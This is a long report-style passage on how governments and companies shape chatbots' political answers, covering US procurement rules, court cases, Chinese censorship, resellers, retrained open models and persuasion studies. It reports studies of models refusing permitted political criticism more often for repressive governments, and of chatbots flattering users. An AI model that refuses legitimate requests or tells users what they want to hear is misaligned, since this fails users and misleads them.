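The budget office had 120 days to explain the order to agencies and took three weeks longer. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for the acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

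An agency that wants more information, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can ask about the system prompt, what the filters block, and bias test results. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include Chinese content rules and California law. Under the memo, agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

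The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, had to turn these principles into enforceable terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It left out the exception for judgments that users can see, so disclosure would no longer have been enough. The draft also barred models from refusing government requests based on the vendor's own policies, although vendors would not have had to retrain their models.

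A second draft followed in June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" neutrality, where the first draft had required only "commercial efforts". In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a contractors' coalition objected that firms supplying someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, which supplies other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The software industry group BSA said the draft's way of implementing the principles was infeasible.

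GSA gave way on most of this. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the replacement, which requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

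| Document | Duty concerning ideology | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | No undisclosed ideological judgments; DEI named | Termination after time to correct; vendor pays to remove the system |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct the fault |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to avoid all such judgments; DEI named | Suspension until corrected; vendor pays reasonable removal costs |
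| GSA draft, June 2026 | Vendor must "ensure" neutrality; DEI not named | Suspension until corrected |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to be factual; government may test for ideological content | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

The original principles still bind federal agencies, because GSA cannot repeal a presidential order. On 20 October, a day after the GSA clause took effect, a Pentagon official sent military buyers templates based on the language that GSA had mostly dropped. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), compliance is mandatory, though each part of the department may adapt the wording to the product and its risks. A company could therefore sell the same model to two departments under different definitions of what is politically acceptable.

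### The missing test for neutrality

Supporters of the order can point to a real failure. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The model was Google's Gemini, and in February 2024 Google had apologised and temporarily stopped it from generating pictures of people. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions has good reason to want it to keep to the facts, just as it expects its staff to keep their politics out of their work.

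Critics reply that nobody has defined what the government is buying. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, pointed out that the March draft contained no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The final clause doesn't either. If an official asks why flood insurance in Florida costs so much and the model mentions climate change, testers might disagree about whether that is unsolicited ideology or part of the answer. China has published the pass marks for its approval test, but the March draft let the US government keep its benchmarks secret, so a vendor could have failed without learning what the test measured.

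Researchers have tried several ways to measure neutrality. One is to send a model matched requests from opposite sides, such as requests to write essays for and against a tax cut, and compare the help it gives. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models from five companies this way with 1,350 pairs of requests, and they scored between 66% and 97% for even-handedness. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the main grading. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers.

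These methods measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still bring up one side's concerns when nobody asked. A survey shows where Americans currently place the political middle, which would be different in France, and an answer that people see as slanted may still be accurate.

The order's two principles can also conflict. A model that gives equal weight to both sides on whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is even-handed but not truthful. No fact settles the right level of income tax, so even-handedness is a sensible aim there. Under a purchasing rule, a government official decides which kind of question each one is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that the phrase "unsolicited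 ideological content" could become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

### Whether a purchasing rule reaches the public

The order applies only to what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Trump went further when he signed it, saying, "I encourage all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

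A purchasing rule could change the chatbots the public uses without any such appeal if companies avoided the expense of separate versions, as Ball and Hackemann suggest they might. Writing a different system prompt for federal users would leave a company's public chatbot unchanged, but a company that retrained its main model to satisfy the government might well give everyone the retrained model.

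Anthropic's experience suggests that separate versions are practical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with dedicated models called Claude Gov, which have fewer usage restrictions than its commercial product. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic arranged suitable access. The March draft of the GSA clause would have forbidden vendors to reuse a model customised for the government with other customers.

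No public evidence shows that a company has changed its public chatbot's political answers to comply with the order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI reported lower bias in its newest models. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but both companies had worked on political bias before, and they also had customers of all political views to please.

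The government can threaten a company with losing much more than a contract. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. After it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" in February 2026 and told every agency to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The dispute was over uses of the model, not its political answers, but an official could threaten a company in the same way over its chatbot's answers about the president.

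### What the First Amendment allows

Under the Constitution, the government can refuse to buy a product it dislikes and can specify what its own chatbot should do, but it may not use its contracts to punish a company for speech elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their political views, and in 2013 that the government could not make groups it funded adopt its opinions as their own.

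In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that she had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, would breach the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, but they may not threaten a company to make it suppress or punish someone else's views. This protection is weaker in practice, since an appeals court in 2025 gave the regulator immunity from damages, finding that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

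*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that a state may not override the company's choices in order to create a better ideological balance. A law that required every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably fail on the same grounds if a chatbot's answers count as somebody's speech.

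Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, ruled in a case against the companion-chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

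The argument for protection is strongest where developers deliberately shape a model's values, as Anthropic does with its constitution, because this resembles an editor's work. A counterargument is that no one at the company chose or even foresaw the particular sentence a user receives. The argument for protection also creates a problem for companies that sell to the government, because the more they insist that a model's answers express their own values, the easier it is for a federal buyer to show that they intentionally built in ideological judgments.

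In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential military system reserves control over its lawful uses. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. For now, a company that resists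 an official demand cannot be sure of winning, even if it has the better argument about speech.

### Attorneys general and a senator

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection laws, can demand documents from a company without first proving that it did anything wrong. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism, although Microsoft's chatbot had declined to produce a ranking. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and asked for internal records on how they trained their models and selected what the models said.

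Whether a president did well on antisemitism is largely a matter of opinion, which makes a claim of consumer fraud hard to prove. But an investigation takes up staff time and legal fees even if it leads nowhere, and a company whose model refused to rank politicians would avoid the next one. Courts provide some protection. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. There is no public sign that any of the four companies changed a model because of Bailey's letters.

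In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google that its open-weight model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, which she called part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could question it, but kept it available to developers by other means. Google said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers. This is the clearest American case of a company restricting a model after an official complained, but the complaint concerned a false and damaging statement about a real person, which any company would fear being sued over.

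### India's advisory

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry also told them not to let their models show bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and to report back within 15 days.

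The permission requirement would in effect have been a licence. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could impose one through an advisory, and start-ups protested. Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it, dropping the permission requirement but keeping the warnings about bias and elections and asking for labels on unreliable models.

Three days earlier, Google had announced that Gemini would not answer certain questions about the Indian election. The advisory may have encouraged this, but Google had already said in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions, and it did the same in other countries. India has since relied mainly on existing law and voluntary guidelines. Its binding rules of February 2026 require labels on synthetic pictures, sound and video, but do not specify how a chatbot should describe Modi. They also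 cut the time platforms have to remove content after an official order from 36 hours to three.

### What European law requires

European Union law does not require a chatbot to be politically neutral or to support any government's position. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to inform chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine, and bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary compliance code lists harmful manipulation among them. The Act imposes further duties on systems intended to influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk, but a general chatbot that discusses an election when asked does not obviously have that purpose.

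The Digital Services Act applies to political content more directly. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. In March 2024 the European Commission used this law to question eight services, including Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, about generative AI. Two months later it threatened Microsoft with a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover for failing to supply documents about Bing's chatbot. The Commission asked how the company controlled false answers about elections, but did not prescribe what the chatbot should say. However, some political speech is illegal in member states. Germany and France criminalize Holocaust denial, for example, and the EU has banned several Russian state outlets from its market.

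A duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vague enough to cause collateral censorship, because the easiest way for a company to comply is to have its chatbot refuse to discuss elections. Regulators sometimes openly ask for such refusals. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested how four chatbots advised voters with different political views. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first, even for voters whose views matched another party's. The authority asked providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. A chatbot that complies treats all parties equally, but it won't tell voters which one would build more houses.

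## Open weights, foreign services and national borders

Training rules, approval tests, filters and contracts work on companies that a government can punish or pay. A user who dislikes what those companies' chatbots say can instead use a foreign service such as ChatGPT, which runs in a data centre abroad, or download an open-weight model and run it at home, without any company's system prompt, filter or log. States can block a foreign service much as they block a website. They can do far less about a model once people have copied the file, but few people own a computer that can run the best models.

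### Services closed from both sides

Neither ChatGPT nor Claude has the approval that China requires before a chatbot's public release. In the first half of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and local authorities punished several website operators for offering access to services such as ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post.

The American companies exclude Chinese users too. On 9 July 2024 OpenAI began blocking programmers' access from unsupported places, including mainland China. Since September 2025 Anthropic's rules have also excluded firms majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever those firms are based. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how Anthropic stepped up detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

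Unlike the BBC and the American-funded Radio Liberty, which worked to get past Soviet jamming and reach listeners, Anthropic and OpenAI turn Chinese users away, partly to stop rivals from copying their models. This leaves Chinese censors with less to block. A company's own government may also order it to cut off foreign users. *US orders Anthropic to disable AI models for all foreign nationals* (Dominican Republic Post) reported such an order in June 2026. Some Swedish officials still had access to Claude in October, so the order either did not cover every model or did not last.

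Turkey tried to remove particular answers. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on X on 9 July 2025, after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdogan, to the republic's founder, Atatürk, and to religious values. The order concerned about 50 posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls it the first official censorship of Grok anywhere. A later order, made on grounds of national security and public order, targeted Grok's whole account on X but not the chatbot built into X. X had not enforced that order when Bianet reported on it.

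Both Turkish orders treated Grok like another person posting on X. This was possible because Grok answers some questions in public, where each reply has a web address that a court can list. Private replies have no such address, so a court that wanted to stop them would have to block the whole service or order the company to change it.

Governments also restrict chatbots for reasons that have little to do with ideology. On 26 October 2026 the Swedish Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers to protect information, having already blocked DeepSeek. Staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The public can still use all these services.

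In 2023, a privacy order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to close ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship. The output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. As with China's block on Instagram, people looked for a way round the restriction because they had just lost a service they used.

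### The market for forbidden access

There is no reliable public count of how many people in China use foreign chatbots. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* says people there can generally get ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Access to Claude is harder to keep because Anthropic suspends accounts it suspects are Chinese. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking selected users for a government ID and a live selfie.

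Resellers have made these obstacles matter less. A "transfer station" buys access to Claude outside China and resells it to customers inside the country, who need neither a foreign phone nor an Anthropic account. ChinaTalk reports that customers can usually buy this access for about 10% of the official price. China Newsweek reported in June 2026 that advertisements for the trade had flooded short-video platforms, including one that offered "pure-blood Claude" at 7% of the normal rate. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude.

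Attempts to measure the trade have counted servers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different figure in its summary, over 10,800 AI relay servers. Neither figure is a good guide to the number of users, since one server might have a single customer or thousands.

The buyers also seem to be mostly programmers who want a better coding tool, so the market is poor evidence of demand for forbidden political information. A programmer using Claude can ask it about 1989, but may be no more interested in doing so than Chen and Yang's students were before someone encouraged them.

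China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about transfer stations on 8 June 2026. It named risks including data leaks, privacy breaches and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). These risks have more to do with information leaving China than with ideas entering it. In *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), the legal newswire MLex took the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its attention from developers to the services that connect users with models.

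According to Sinocism's translation, the ministry's notice mentions operators who leak or resell customers' data. This privacy concern is reasonable, because a transfer station handles both the question and the answer, and its operator can keep them. Someone who uses one to avoid a Chinese chatbot's logs may leave the same record with an unlicensed business, which the police can search.

### Altered copies of open models

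A company can quickly shut down a hosted service, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and those people can also retrain it.

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American AI search company Perplexity published a retrained copy called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity's *R1 1776* says the aim was to remove the Communist Party's censorship. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the model covered a wider range of topics without losing overall performance.

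In April 2025 Microsoft also released a retrained R1. The company said it answered 99.3% of prompts on subjects that the original had blocked, about the same as Perplexity's version. That November the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released a version that was 55% smaller and, it said, also free of Chinese censorship. Multiverse tested political openness with only about 25 questions and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

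These companies mostly tested their own products, and they mainly checked whether the model would answer. A model can answer willingly but poorly, as Naseh and colleagues found with a retrained R1's description of Qin Yongmin. A test for evasion can also miss an answer that repeats the official account. The retrained models are good evidence that outsiders can remove most of R1's refusals, but weaker evidence that none of the official outlook remains.

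Retraining a model for another purpose may leave its political slant in place. According to China Media Project research described by the Jamestown Foundation, a chatbot for a local language in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. Anyone can also retrain a model in the opposite direction, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama.

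### Memory, skill and download sites

R1 has 671 billion weights. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, the weights alone need about 336 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16. A model with 8 billion weights needs only about 4 gigabytes and will run on that laptop, but it stores fewer facts and invents more. This matters especially for political questions, because the training text often contained least about the people a state most wants forgotten. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* points out that companies pay no licence fee to run such models on machines they already own, though the models keep growing and need more memory and computing power.

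A user can rent a large enough computer, but a Chinese cloud company would again be an intermediary, and renting abroad again means problems with payment and blocked connections. Running a model takes less skill than it used to, because free programs now download and start one in a few clicks. Choosing a model is harder, because a user who finds a file labelled "uncensored" has to trust the label or test the model.

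People also need a way to get the model file. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, though unofficial mirrors copy its contents. Chinese developers also publish their weights on domestic sites, which the authorities could order to remove an altered copy. That would slow people down but not stop them, because a 4-gigabyte file fits on the cheapest memory stick and its copies are identical, unlike the carbon copies made by samizdat typists.

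The state has the most power over a model before its release. Tech Policy Press argues that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and that officials must therefore have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Officials may become stricter. *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a possible ban on overseas access to the most advanced models. A month later, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) suggested that the government was moving towards three tiers, in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

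Restricting foreigners' access to Chinese open-weight models would also affect users in China, because a company cannot post a file on a public site and limit it to residents. A model that had to stay in the country would probably have to be kept on its developer's servers, behind the filters. People everywhere who run models on their own computers would then be left with older or weaker ones.

### Chinese models in American products

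Open weights also carry restrictions beyond the country that imposed them, because every copy contains whatever post-training put into the weights. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the largest family there, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In autumn 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025).

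Two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating companies' use of Chinese AI models in April 2026. In letters to companies, they listed censorship among the risks, along with data security and the copying of American models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November.

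IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives most of the details of how companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It thought that replacing one would take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model.

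Chinese open-weight models are hard to trace. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Spending figures don't reveal their use either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The report's 12 recommendations include a list of AI components for every product, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American programme to build open-weight models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery said that companies "ignore security and safety issues" when an alternative costs less.

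The chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment from American networks. The comparison suits the security risks better than the ideological ones. A program that summarises support calls has little reason to mention the Communist Party. A travel assistant might be more likely to raise political subjects, since CEIAS found that Qwen called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in reply to a question about food. Airbnb's customised version may behave differently, and there is no public evidence that it has made such claims to guests. The ideological risk could grow if CNAS (2026), an American think tank, is right that Chinese models follow the Party more closely with each new release.

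### Refusing to criticise other countries' rulers

American models also refuse some political requests more often when the subject is a government that punishes its critics. The best evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which found that Claude would write a pamphlet against King Charles but not against Thailand's king. The board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

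Of the seven kinds of request, two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether to support a leader, and two asked for a justification of political violence or a limerick about it. For each of four targets in each place, the researchers made every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable replies. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud companies' optional filters, so neither the user's location nor those filters can explain the results.

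The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The sample had only ten places, so this estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 27. The models refused the other requests at similar rates for both groups, 41% for opinion questions and more than 90% for requests involving violence.

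Eight of the ten models show how much the results for critical material varied.

| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

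The study could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed associations from their training text, later training may have made them cautious about anything that could get someone arrested, or a company may have decided to avoid trouble. Google made both the model with no refusals and one with a gap of 29 points, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain its results. The results for Taiwan are hard to explain by local law. Taiwan has robust free speech, yet the models refused to criticise its authorities more often than they refused to criticise those of one of the restrictive countries.

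Caution about users' safety probably explains part of the gap. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and someone might carry a flyer into the street. Among replies that advised against protesting, 57% mentioned risk when the country was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. But a model's stated reason is not a reliable guide to why it refused. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although nothing in the request suggested that the user was in Thailand.

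In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, calls it a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive regimes. That fairly describes the pattern, but it does not establish that any of those regimes caused it. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts the study with a July 2026 proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission, which was concerned that AI companies might secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert considers that concern speculative and the problem raised by the Oversight Board real.

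The opinion questions provide some direct evidence that a model's political leanings come with its weights. The DeepSeek models ran mainly on American servers, outside the company's own service. All 60 of the DeepSeek-V3.2 answers that gave an opinion about China's authorities were favourable. For R1 the figure was 84% of 56 answers, while only 2% of its answers about Turkey's authorities were favourable.

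### Radio, smuggled books and model files

Foreign chatbots and downloaded models serve the same purpose for dissatisfied citizens as short-wave radio and smuggled books once did, but they fail in different ways.

| | Short-wave radio | Smuggled book | Foreign chatbot | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | A cheap receiver | A supplier | A VPN or a reseller | The file and enough memory |
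| How the state interferes | Jamming | Searches and seizure | Blocking and pressure on resellers | Control of release and download sites |
| Can the foreign source cut off the user? | Only by going off the air | No | Yes, at any time | No |
| Who may learn of the use? | Anyone who overhears | The supplier | The company and any reseller | Nobody, if the computer is offline |
| How current is it? | Daily news | Fixed at printing | Often current, through web search | Fixed at the end of training |

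Copying banned books has become far easier. A smuggler had to carry each title separately, but one model file contains at least a rough account of thousands of them and can be used to explain them in many languages. Translation once took months and a willing expert, and now takes seconds on a laptop. Unlike a faithful copy, however, a model can misstate what a book says.

Training a capable new model still takes a data centre, and so does running the largest models for many people. A state or a company can therefore decide which models come out next, even if it cannot withdraw those already released. Downloaded models also go out of date, which helps censors. A short-wave radio bought in 1960 could pick up the news in 1980, but a model downloaded in 2025 contains no information about a protest in 2026. To find out about it, the owner has to connect the model to the internet, where the state's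 blocks apply again.

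## How private conversation changes the balance between state and user

A chatbot writes only for the person using it, who can answer back. This gives curious citizens help that no earlier medium offered, but it also gives states new ways to influence people.

### Replies made to order and follow-up questions

Suppose that a town's pumps fail in a storm and Anna's flat floods. The local paper describes the storm. A chatbot can explain what a ground-floor tenant may claim, what to photograph and how to word the letter, even if it avoids politics. This helps Anna, but the chatbot can also tailor the official account to each user. It might stress the record rainfall to Anna, and the plans for a flood barrier to a builder who needs work. If a newspaper printed different stories for different readers, any two of them could find out by comparing copies. People expect chatbot replies to differ,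 so they would learn little about such tailoring by comparing them.

Follow-up questions favour the user over the state. If a city's pumps fail, a user can ask who maintained them, where the money went and how the chatbot knows. The user can also ask who would be to blame for the same failure in a Canadian city, and then apply the answer to their own city.

Private conversation also helps the state, because a chatbot can respond to each of a user's objections for as long as the user likes. The commentators who posted for China's government avoided arguing with critics, perhaps because a public argument would have drawn attention to the criticism. An argument with a chatbot has no onlookers, and one model can hold millions of these arguments at once.

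### Memory and agreement

Many chatbots keep notes on a user or can consult earlier conversations. Users then don't have to explain a problem again, but the notes add to the record of what worries them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which giving the AI access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, though it did not make the AI more likeable. People may take political remarks more seriously from an AI they see as a friend, but this finding doesn't show that they do.

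Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) counts support for a user's existing political views as one form of it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a language model rate conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on 30 tasks, and in every task the chatbots on average flattered and agreed with users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse people's beliefs almost 50% more than other humans do, and that users trust them more for it.

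A chatbot that tends to agree with its users reinforces what they already think. If a user blames the town hall, the chatbot may tell her that her anger is justified, which no state newspaper would do. If she trusts the mayor, it may strengthen that trust. This tendency, called sycophancy, therefore suits a government best when most people already accept the government's account.

Agreeing with users is also a poor way to change their minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which a chatbot that consistently opposed their arguments shifted their opinions more than one that consistently supported them. A company that wants to please its customers would therefore train a chatbot differently from a state that wants to convert its critics. Restrictions on certain subjects also interrupt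 the agreement, and users may become suspicious of a chatbot that is warm about everything else but recites a stock phrase about the Party.

### How much a conversation persuades

The largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the test, agreement ended up 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

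Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the gain for GPT-4.5 was 52%. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The difference Hackenburg and colleagues measured was only three or four points, but their result is the better guide because their sample was much larger. When they contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

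In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations moved people's support 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements.

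The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. It also ran one in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double figures. Most Americans had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. A state should likewise find it easier to change opinions on an obscure policy than on a famous leader.

### Why personal details matter less than facts

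Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot to each person increased its persuasiveness far less than other changes did. They were testing the common fear that a chatbot will persuade by finding each person's weak spots. They gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine details such as age, gender and party.

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
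|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |

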